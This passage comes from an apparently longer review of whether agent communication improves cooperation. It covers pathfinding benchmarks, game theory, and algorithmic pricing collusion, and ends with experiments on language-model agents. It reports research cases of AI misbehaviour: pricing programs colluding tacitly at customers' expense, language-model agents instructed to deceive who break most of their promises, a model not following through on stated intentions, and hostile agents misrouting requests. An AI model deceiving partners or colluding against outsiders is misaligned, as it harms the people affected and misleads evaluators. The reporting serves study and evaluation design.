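The pathfinding comparisons are larger, but they control fewer of the differences between methods. In the 2025 paper *POGEMA*, Skrynnik and colleagues tested 12 methods on six sets of maps, with 3,376 episodes for one-shot tasks and the same number for lifelong tasks. Central planners ranked first for performance, cooperation and unfamiliar maps in both kinds of task.

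The table covers the eight methods for one-shot tasks. The puzzles are the 5-by-5 maps used for the Cooperation score, and the last column gives the average path length for one agent alone on a large city map.

| Method | Messages | Puzzles solved | Total steps per puzzle | Steps when alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaCAM | Central planner | 100% | 21 | 180 |
| SCRIMP | Yes | 85% | 78 | 756 |
| DCC | Yes | 74% | 94 | 190 |
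| QPLEX | No | 51% | 235 | 795 |
| IQL | No | 47% | 250 | 1,097 |
| VDN | No | 45% | 242 | 1,114 |
| MAMBA | Yes | 40% | 174 | 416 |
| QMIX | No | 35% | 253 | 1,056 |

SCRIMP and DCC, which were designed for pathfinding, solved far more tasks than the general learning methods. On pieces of city maps, the general methods solved no tasks, even with 64 agents, the smallest team tested there.

The better results of SCRIMP and DCC may not be due to messages, which most of the other methods do not use. Both also learn from expert examples, unlike the general methods, and SCRIMP has a built-in procedure for breaking ties between agents that want the same cell. MAMBA, a general method that uses messages, solved fewer puzzles than three of the four methods without them, though it needed fewer steps.

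In the last column, the agent has no other agent to communicate with, yet IQL and VDN took about six times as many steps as LaCAM. Their poor team scores must therefore partly reflect agents that cannot find their own way across a large map. SCRIMP has the same problem, with paths four times as long as necessary.

In lifelong tasks, Follower and MATS-LP, which don't use messages, did best after the central planner, RHCR. On the unfamiliar city maps with 64 agents, MATS-LP and RHCR both reached 1.57 goals per step. With 256 agents, Follower reached 4.81 and RHCR 5.13. The relative gap was wider on the small puzzles, where RHCR reached 0.54 goals per step, MATS-LP 0.39 and Follower 0.32. MAMBA, the only lifelong method with messages, reached 0.13. The performance lost when agents act separately therefore seems to depend heavily on how often they block one another.

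Skrynnik and colleagues acknowledge that POGEMA does not separate the effect of communication from the other differences between methods. Their results rank complete systems, so the ranking does not measure how much messages contribute to performance.

### How LC-MAPF agents use their messages

LC-MAPF, the method with learned messages described earlier, is a better test because its closest silent relative, MAPF-GPT, learns from the same kind of examples and has a similar input. At every step, an LC-MAPF agent does the following:

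1. It compresses its observation into a small set of numbers.
2. It receives a message from each of up to 12 nearby agents, along with its own last message.
3. It combines these with its compressed observation to produce a new message.
4. After four rounds of exchange, it turns the result into a probability for each move and picks one at random according to those probabilities.

The only training target is the central planner's move for each agent; the messages themselves have no target. If a different message from agent A would have made agent B's prediction more accurate, the training algorithm adjusts the network so that A's message is closer to that one. Over repeated rounds of messages, B can also pass on to agent C what it has received from A.

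LC-MAPF matches or beats MAPF-GPT's success rates with 3 million parameters, compared with MAPF-GPT's 85 million. The result for path costs is less clear. On mazes, MAPF-GPT's median cost was 1.24 times that of the central planner LaCAM*, and LC-MAPF's was 1.30, but MAPF-GPT's average was slightly higher, at 1.42 compared with 1.40. MAPF-GPT also solved fewer mazes, so if the costs cover only solved tasks, its median may leave out some of the hardest ones.

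Vyaltsev and colleagues then interfered with the trained network's messages in three ways. The table shows the results for the largest team in each test.

| Change | Maps and team | Settings | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of rounds | Warehouse, 192 agents | 1, 2, 3, 4, 8 | 0%, 0%, 74%, 94%, 94% |
| Neighbours whose messages an agent receives | Mazes, 64 agents | 0, 1, 3, 7, 12 | 6%, 18%, 58%, 79%, 87% |
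| Messages replaced with random numbers | Random maps, 64 agents | None, 20%, 50% | 98%, 93%, 77% |

Smaller teams needed less communication. With 24 agents in a maze, messages from three neighbours were enough to solve every task. On random maps with up to 32 agents, the agents solved every task even when half the messages were noise, though they attempted many more collisions. These results show that the trained agents rely on their messages, and more so when crowded.

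### Why cutting the messages does not measure silence

In the same results, agents limited to one round of communication solved no warehouse tasks, even in teams of 32. These agents act without learning anything from their neighbours' messages, because every agent sends the same starting message in the first round, whatever its situation. Their failure doesn't necessarily show that silent agents can't solve these tasks, or that success depends entirely on messages.

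But the researchers trained the network to choose a move after four rounds. Stopping after one removes the messages and also three quarters of the repeated processing that the network performs on its own observation. The second test keeps all four rounds and removes only the neighbours' messages. In mazes, agents without these messages solved 96% of tasks in teams of eight and 28% in teams of 32. The two tests used different maps, so their results are not directly comparable, but they give very different impressions of how the same network performs without messages.

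Neither version was trained to act without messages. During training, a neighbour's message may have been the easiest way to find out which agent would give way, leaving the network little reason to learn to predict this from positions, goals and recent moves. A network trained without messages from the start would have had to learn to do so. Random messages are a harsher test than missing ones because an agent may act on false information.

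MAPF-GPT trained without messages, but that is not its only difference from LC-MAPF. MAPF-GPT learned from a billion pairs of observations and actions. LC-MAPF learned from about 750 million, including examples from house-like maps that MAPF-GPT never had, and it uses several newer network components. The training data or the network design might therefore explain LC-MAPF's advantage. Size does not explain it, because LC-MAPF is the smaller model, which should be a disadvantage.

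In *Advancing Learnable Multi-Agent Pathfinding Solvers with Active Fine-Tuning*, Andreychuk, Yakovlev and colleagues (2025) improved MAPF-GPT without adding messages, which is direct evidence that the original was not the best possible policy without communication. They let the policy run, took snapshots at regular intervals and used a fast planner to estimate the remaining cost from each one. The remaining cost should fall as agents approach their goals, so a sharp rise between two snapshots means that the agents have made a mistake. They then used a slower and better planner to solve the task from just before the mistake, and added its moves to the training data.

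After this extra training, a network with 2 million parameters and no communication matched the one with 85 million. Andreychuk and colleagues did not change what the agents could observe, so the earlier 2-million-parameter network had performed worse because it was poorly trained. LC-MAPF still had a higher success rate than the improved network when Vyaltsev and colleagues compared them, but nobody knows how much more a network without communication could improve.

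### Messages that settle who goes first

Messages can also fail to help. *Decentralized Master-Mind* (Vyaltsev, Andreychuk and colleagues, 2026) trained four communicating methods on a corridor where two agents must swap ends and one can move into a side cell to let the other pass. In some training examples the first agent gives way, and in others the second does. At one moment both solutions are still possible and exactly one agent should move, but the examples do not favour either agent.

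LC-MAPF agents exchanged four rounds of messages at this point and still chose a valid pair of moves only about half the time. Two methods based on graph networks, MAGAT+ and HMAGAT, also chose a valid pair only about half the time. In all three methods, each agent correctly learned to move with a probability of about 1/2, but the agents drew their moves independently.

Vyaltsev and colleagues explain this by splitting the mismatch between the agents and the expert planner into three terms:

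mismatch = TC(A | X) + Σ I(Aᵤ; X₋ᵤ | Xᵤ) + Σ learning errorᵤ

Here A is the expert's joint action, X is everything the agents know when they act, Xᵤ is what agent u knows and X₋ᵤ is what only the others know. The terms stand for different problems:

- **Action coupling**, TC(A | X), is the dependence between the expert's moves that remains even when we know everything the agents know. In the corridor it is 1 bit, because once we know whether one agent moves, we know what the other does.
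- **Missing information** is how much better we could predict agent u's correct move if we also had what the others know.
- **Learning error** is the difference between agent u's policy and the best prediction it could make from its own information.

Ordinary messages reduce the second term but not the first, because two agents with exactly the same information can still randomise their actions independently.

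In Master-Mind, agents make random choices while they are still exchanging messages. Each agent starts with random preferences over its five possible moves and sends them to its neighbours. It then draws a tentative move, shifts its preferences a quarter of the way towards that move, and sends the new preferences. After four rounds, it takes the move it now prefers. If one agent leans towards going first, the other can lean towards waiting. In the corridor, this produced valid pairs of moves 94.8% of the time with four rounds and 99.9% with twelve.

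This success depended on replacing many of the agents' tentative moves with the expert's move during training. The researchers kept doing this 80% of the time until the end. When they phased it out completely, Master-Mind fell to 50%, no better than the others. The agents had the same network and the same channel in both cases, so having a channel does not guarantee that agents will learn to use it.

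The three terms measure how well agents imitate the expert, but agents that imitate it poorly can still perform well. If both corridor agents follow the rule "the agent on the left goes first", they never match the expert's even split, but they choose a valid pair every time without messages. The 1 bit of coupling therefore measures the difficulty of copying a planner that picks at random between equally good solutions, not a loss in performance that agents must accept when they can't communicate.

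On POGEMA, the best version of Master-Mind, which had extra training by reinforcement learning, solved all warehouse tasks with 192 agents and 92% of city-map tasks with 256 agents. LC-MAPF solved 94% and 80%, respectively. Without the extra training, Master-Mind still generally did better than LC-MAPF, with the same basic network and training data. This is a well-controlled test of how agents should use a communication channel, but it does not show how much the channel improves performance, because both methods have one.

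Master-Mind also solved 1,598 of 1,600 tasks on MovingAI, a set of large maps with up to 8,000 agents, while the best purely search-based planner solved 1,569. This is consistent with the ordering of values, which concerns the best possible central plan, whereas these planners had ten minutes per task and sometimes ran out of time. In these tests, Master-Mind also used collision shielding and a rule that stops the team from returning to an earlier arrangement, both of which use every agent's position.

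### A comparison that would isolate the value of messages

None of these pathfinding studies trains the same network both with and without messages. Vyaltsev and colleagues, who tested Master-Mind's messages, point out that removing part of a trained network's messages shows what that network relies on, but not how well a network retrained without that part would do.

A fair comparison would start with two copies of one untrained network. In one copy, agents would receive their neighbours' messages. In the other, each agent would receive only its own messages, so that it could still process its observation for the same number of rounds. Researchers would give both copies the same observations, examples and training time, tune each separately, and repeat the training with several random seeds. They would leave out CS-PIBT, because it passes information between agents. Ideally, they would also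 run the comparison both with and without the neighbours' goals in the observation, because messages add less when agents can already see where the others are going.

A third team could have a shared list of random numbers instead of messages, loaded before the start. With the rule "on an even number, the agent on the left goes first", its agents could switch between the two corridor solutions without clashing. If this team did as well as the one with messages, the messages would be helping agents make compatible choices rather than giving them information about the world.

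Agents should not be trained only to copy a central planner, because its actions can be a poor guide for agents with less information. When the rescuers lose 20 points for splitting up, they do best by ignoring their signals. But a planner that can observe the victim always sends both rescuers to the victim's door, so rescuers that copy it as closely as they can will follow their signals. Both teams should therefore finish their training on the team's reward.

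Finally, some of the maps should be small enough for a planner to find a provably optimal solution. On those maps, the performance gap between that solution and the team without communication would be an upper limit on the performance lost without communication, even if the team was trained imperfectly.

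## Which parts of cooperation does a silent benchmark leave untested?

Even an exact figure for the performance lost without messages would cover only the kind of cooperation the task requires. Agents that steer around one another never have to ask for help, keep a promise or settle a dispute. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) takes a broader view of cooperation, which includes any way for people or machines to improve their joint welfare. It divides the skills needed into understanding, communication, commitment and institutions. The driving examples in the table come from that paper.

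| Skill | Example from driving | Does a silent task with a shared reward exercise it? |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Judging whether a pedestrian looking at a phone has noticed the car | Yes, unless a convention is enough to succeed |
| Communication | Warning the cars behind about debris on the road | Only implicitly, through movement |
| Commitment | Assuring another driver that you will cross their lane and not stay in it | No, because nobody gains by going back on their word |
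| Institutions | Setting congestion charges that benefit drivers as a whole | Only informal conventions |

Understanding, in this sense, covers other agents' beliefs, incentives and capabilities. Agents with a shared reward have the same incentives, so they do not need to discover each other's. They may still need to work out what a teammate knows or is about to do, although the blind StarCraft policies and the Prediction Game show that agents can often succeed without doing so.

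Dafoe and colleagues count both informal norms and formal systems, such as legal systems, as institutions. Silent agents can learn a norm such as "agents heading right go first". POGEMA's default collision rule, which uses index numbers to decide which agent gets a contested cell, works more like a traffic law, but the designers wrote it and the agents can't replace it with a better one.

### What silence removes, and what a shared reward removes

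Agents that can't send messages can't ask each other where they are going. Two warehouse robots can't agree that one will clear the north shelves and the other the south, so each has to rely on a convention or watch where the other starts. They also can't promise to wait next time in return for going first now, or bargain over who takes the longer route.

A silent benchmark also leaves out lying and verbal manipulation. In the earlier example of the hospital and grocery errands, where the more urgent one goes first, a shopper that cared only about its own time could claim to have an emergency if agents could talk.

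Silence only partly explains these gaps. When agents share a reward, none of them gains by deceiving another, and they have nothing to bargain over because the same plan is best for all of them. They also need no guarantee that promises will be kept, since an agent that broke a useful promise would lower its own reward. Adding a message channel to such a benchmark would let agents make requests and agreements, but they would still have no incentive to lie.

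Designers can choose independently whether agents have a communication channel and whether they share a reward. StarCraft teams and the agents in Speaker-Listener both share a reward, but only the Speaker-Listener agents have a channel. POGEMA's agents have separate rewards by default and no channel. Programs that negotiate on behalf of two companies also have separate rewards, but they can communicate.

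### Avoiding a collision and resisting temptation

Two small games show why it matters whether rewards are shared. In each game, agents A and B choose at the same time, and each entry lists A's reward, then B's. In the collision game, both agents want to enter the same free cell.

| Collision game | B goes | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| **A goes** | 0, 0 | 3, 2 |
| **A waits** | 2, 3 | 1, 1 |

The other game is the prisoner's dilemma, with the payoffs from *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026).

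| Prisoner's dilemma | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In the collision game, A should wait if B goes, because it gets 2 instead of 0, and go if B waits, because it gets 3 instead of 1. Once both agents have settled on who goes first, neither gains by departing from that order, so they only need to settle on the same order.

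In the prisoner's dilemma, agent A earns more by defecting whatever agent B does: 5 instead of 3 if B cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if B defects. The same is true of B, so both defect and earn 1, although both could have earned 3 by cooperating. Better predictions don't help, because each agent would still defect if it knew what the other was going to do.

Giving both agents the sum of the two rewards removes the dilemma but leaves the collision problem as hard as before. In the dilemma, each agent then receives 6 if both cooperate, 5 if only one does and 2 if neither does, so each should cooperate regardless of what the other does. In the collision game, each receives 5 if exactly one agent goes, 2 if both wait and 0 if both go, so the agents still have to choose different actions.

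Messages also work differently in the two games. In the collision game, "I'm going first" is believable because an agent that expects the other to wait does best by going. But a channel does not solve the problem of commitment. In a single round of the dilemma, a promise to cooperate is not believable, because if the partner trusts it and cooperates, the agent that made it earns 5 by defecting and only 3 by cooperating.

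Dafoe and colleagues place games on a scale from pure common interest, through mixed motives, to pure conflict. Both games above have mixed motives, and so does POGEMA under its default reward, which each agent earns only for its own arrival. The corridor resembles the collision game because if both agents keep going, they both get stuck.

A crowded map can come closer to the dilemma. In the lifelong version, an agent might reach more goals by pushing into every gap at a busy crossing, even if this delays five others and everyone would do better by taking turns. Giving all agents the same network doesn't remove this incentive, because their rewards are still separate. Retaliation would also be difficult, because an agent would have to keep track of which neighbour had pushed in, and its view doesn't identify its neighbours.

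### Silent programs that keep prices high

Agents that meet repeatedly can escape the dilemma without messages if each sees what the other did last time, because defecting now may bring retaliation later. But their cooperation may harm others. For example, two competing shops each gain by undercutting the other. Both earn more if neither undercuts than if both do, but their customers then pay more.

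*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) tested whether simple learning programs would reach this outcome by themselves. In the main version, two simulated firms sell similar products. In every period, each firm chooses one of 15 prices, which range from just below the competitive price to just above the monopoly price, which maximises their joint profit. Each firm uses Q-learning and observes only the two prices from the previous period. It therefore learns a value for each of its 15 prices after each of the 225 possible pairs of previous prices, or 3,375 values in all. The programs start by choosing at random and explore less over time. They cannot send messages, and nobody tells them to collude.

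The researchers ran 1,000 sessions for each setting of the learning parameters, and stopped a session once neither program's strategy had changed for 100,000 periods. They then calculated the profit gain:

Δ = (π − π_N) / (π_M − π_N)

Here π is the average profit per firm, π_N the profit under competition and π_M the profit at the monopoly price. Competition gives a Δ of 0 and perfect collusion gives 1. The average Δ ranged from 0.70 to 0.90, depending on the learning parameters. *Artificial Collusion* (den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel, 2022), a critique of the study, gives the competitive profit as 0.223 and the monopoly profit as 0.338. At a Δ of 0.85, each firm therefore earns about 0.32, 44% more than under competition. The average Δ fell to 0.64 with three firms and 0.56 with four.

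High prices alone do not prove collusion, since the programs might not have learned that undercutting is profitable. Calvano and colleagues therefore forced one program to cut its price for a single period. The other program then cut its own price, for example from 1.78 to about 1.54, and both usually returned to their old prices within five to seven periods. This price war made the original cut unprofitable in more than 95% of cases. Most of the extra profit from high prices disappeared when the programs had no memory, and so could not retaliate, or when they gave little weight to future profits.

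### The dispute over what the programs learned

Den Boer and colleagues tested a simplified version with only two prices. The programs did not reliably learn collusive strategies, and many of the high prices did not depend on punishment. Non-collusive strategies can produce the same dip and recovery after a forced price cut. Another objection is that learning is slow. With parameters in the middle of the range that Calvano and colleagues tested, it took 850,000 periods on average, which is more than 2,300 years at one price a day or about 19 months at one a minute.

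Epivent and Lambin (2024), in *On algorithmic collusion and reward–punishment schemes*, observed that price increases also set off price wars, which is odd if the wars are meant to punish undercutting.

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic collusion*, distinguish genuine collusion, in which the threat of retaliation keeps prices high, from spurious collusion, in which pricing programs have missed a chance to earn more. They produced spurious collusion in programs without memory by setting the initial value of every price far too high. When these programs explored at random instead, they almost always settled on a price of about 1.07, where the unit cost was 1 and the monopoly price was 2. Programs with memory and enough patience earned more than 80% of monopoly profits under random exploration and punished price cuts.

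*Learning to Charge More* (Chica, Guo and Lerman, 2025) proves that spurious collusion can also arise by chance. If all firms happen to charge the high price throughout the exploration phase, none of them learns that undercutting would be more profitable, and the price stays high. The competitive price can also become fixed by chance in this way.

The objection about speed has since weakened. In *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026), more advanced algorithms learned collusive pricing much faster than Q-learning in some runs. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) describes evidence from a real market, German petrol stations, where margins rose after both stations in a local duopoly adopted pricing software, but not when only one did. As Calvano and colleagues point out, such studies usually cannot identify what caused the high prices.

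Distinguishing genuine from spurious collusion helps predict when prices will stay high, but in both cases customers pay more and the programs exchange no messages. Forbidding messages therefore does not rule out collusion, and it leaves investigators with no messages to read. A benchmark that measured only the agents' own rewards would count these high prices as successful cooperation. To detect the harm, it would also have to measure the effect on outsiders.

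### Language models with and without a channel

Experiments with language models give a more direct comparison, because researchers can add or remove a message channel and leave the rest of the game almost unchanged. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) uses a public goods game with five agents. In each round, every agent receives 20 tokens and decides how many to put into a common pool, which is multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally. A contributor gets back only 0.32 of each token, so each agent earns more by keeping everything. But if all five contribute everything, they each end the round with 32 tokens instead of 20.

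Across six models, agents on average contributed something 59% of the time without messages, 70% with private messages only and 92% with public ones. Grok 3's rate rose from 4.5% to 95% when it had both kinds of message. Qwen Plus reached only 62% with both, and it did not follow through on about a fifth of the messages in which it stated an intention. Claude Sonnet 4.5 contributed even without messages, but public messages raised its average contribution from 10 tokens to 20.

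Each condition had only five trials, so the direction of the overall effect is more reliable than the exact figures. Silent Gemini 2.5 Flash agents cooperated 55.5% of the time in this experiment and 96% of the time in another under the same conditions. Newer models now outperform all six. Messages do not always increase cooperation. In a prisoner's dilemma in *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (2025), they slightly reduced it between GPT-4o agents.

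Tirapongprasert and colleagues had copies of Gemma-3-12B, a small open model, play 30 rounds of the dilemma shown above. The game reversed 10% of moves at random, so an agent could not be sure whether its partner had meant to defect. Agents told only to maximise their own payoff returned to cooperation after both had defected with probability 0.09 without messages and 0.22 with them. In one game, an agent announced a defection but said it hoped both would cooperate from then on, and they soon did.

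The channel also helped agents that the researchers had instructed to deceive. These agents broke 84% of their promises to cooperate. In the dilemma, their partners could retaliate by defecting. Retaliation was harder in a four-player game in which agents either harvest apples for themselves or clean up pollution, because cleaning benefits everyone, including cheats. Deceivers had pledged to clean in 43% of the rounds in which they harvested. One deceiver among three benevolent agents earned 3.76 per round without messages and 7.13 with them, while the others' earnings fell from 2.14 to 1.38 each. The group's total earnings still rose from 10.18 to 11.27, so the fraud would have looked like an improvement if judged by team score alone.

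### DecArena: local observations, but messages required

A benchmark can keep observations local and still require agents to communicate. *DecArena* (Cheng, Rokhlenko and colleagues, 2026) places language-model agents on a network where each can message only its neighbours. The agents own small programs called tools, drawn from a bank of more than 100,000. One agent receives a task, such as applying two named tools to a piece of text and merging the results with a third. It knows which tools it needs but not who owns them, and no agent has a map of the network or a directory of tools.

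An agent that receives a request can reject it, run one of its own tools and return the result, or forward the request to its neighbours. Only a tool's owner can run it, and other agents cannot guess the output because it depends on a secret key. A team that cannot communicate would therefore fail every task that needs another agent's tool, no matter how well its members predicted one another.

DecArena gives three scores. Success is the share of tasks with exactly the right final answer. Collaboration measures whether agents request the right tools from others, get the results back and use them correctly. Efficiency falls when they contact more agents or take more rounds than necessary. The table gives results for the model Qwen3.8 27B, in per cent.

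| How agents handle requests | Success | Collaboration | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the current observation only | 5.2 | 27.5 | 37.5 |
| The same, with instructions to seek and offer help | 7.8 | 37.6 | 60.3 |
| Forward every request to all neighbours | 40.6 | 68.7 | 45.7 |
| Use a route to each tool, given only to the starting agent | 33.6 | 63.9 | 68.7 |
| GraphHarness | 53.7 | 58.1 | 71.5 |

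In GraphHarness, Cheng and colleagues' own method, agents exchange information about routes with their neighbours before the test, and then remember which neighbours were helpful.

In DecArena, the team failed two in three tasks even when the starting agent knew the way to every tool. A likely reason is that the agents along the route decided for themselves whether to pass a request on. DecArena can also detect when agents fail to ask the right agent or return a useful result, but a silent task can't detect any of these failures because its agents never make requests.

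DecArena still does not test commitment, because its agents share one objective and have no reason to demand anything in return for help. The task also gives each tool an exact name, so agents rarely need to clarify what they mean.

### The case for keeping agents silent

Messages can hide weak coordination. If every agent reports what it sees to one teammate and follows that teammate's orders, the team is effectively centrally planned, and its score mostly reflects how well one agent plans. Without messages, agents have to coordinate through their own policies, even if those policies rely on conventions.

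Channels can also fail in the field, as with the hospital robots' intermittent connection, and slow channels may cause problems too. *Cooperation Breakdown in LLM Agents Under Communication Delays*, a 2026 study, tested pairs of language-model agents in a continuous version of the prisoner's dilemma. As the delay grew, mutual cooperation first fell and then rose again. Results from a simulator with instant messages may therefore be a poor guide to a team whose messages arrive late.

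Agents that depend on messages are vulnerable to false ones. Cheng and colleagues gave DecArena agents two recommendations for where to send each request, one right and one wrong. GraphHarness's success rate was 27.2%, compared with 53.7% when the recommendations agreed. In a separate test, one agent that deliberately forwarded requests to the least promising neighbour cut the success rate to 22.5%, and three such agents cut it to 3.2%. Nobody can mislead a silent team with false messages, but a hostile agent could still block its way or deceive it through movement.
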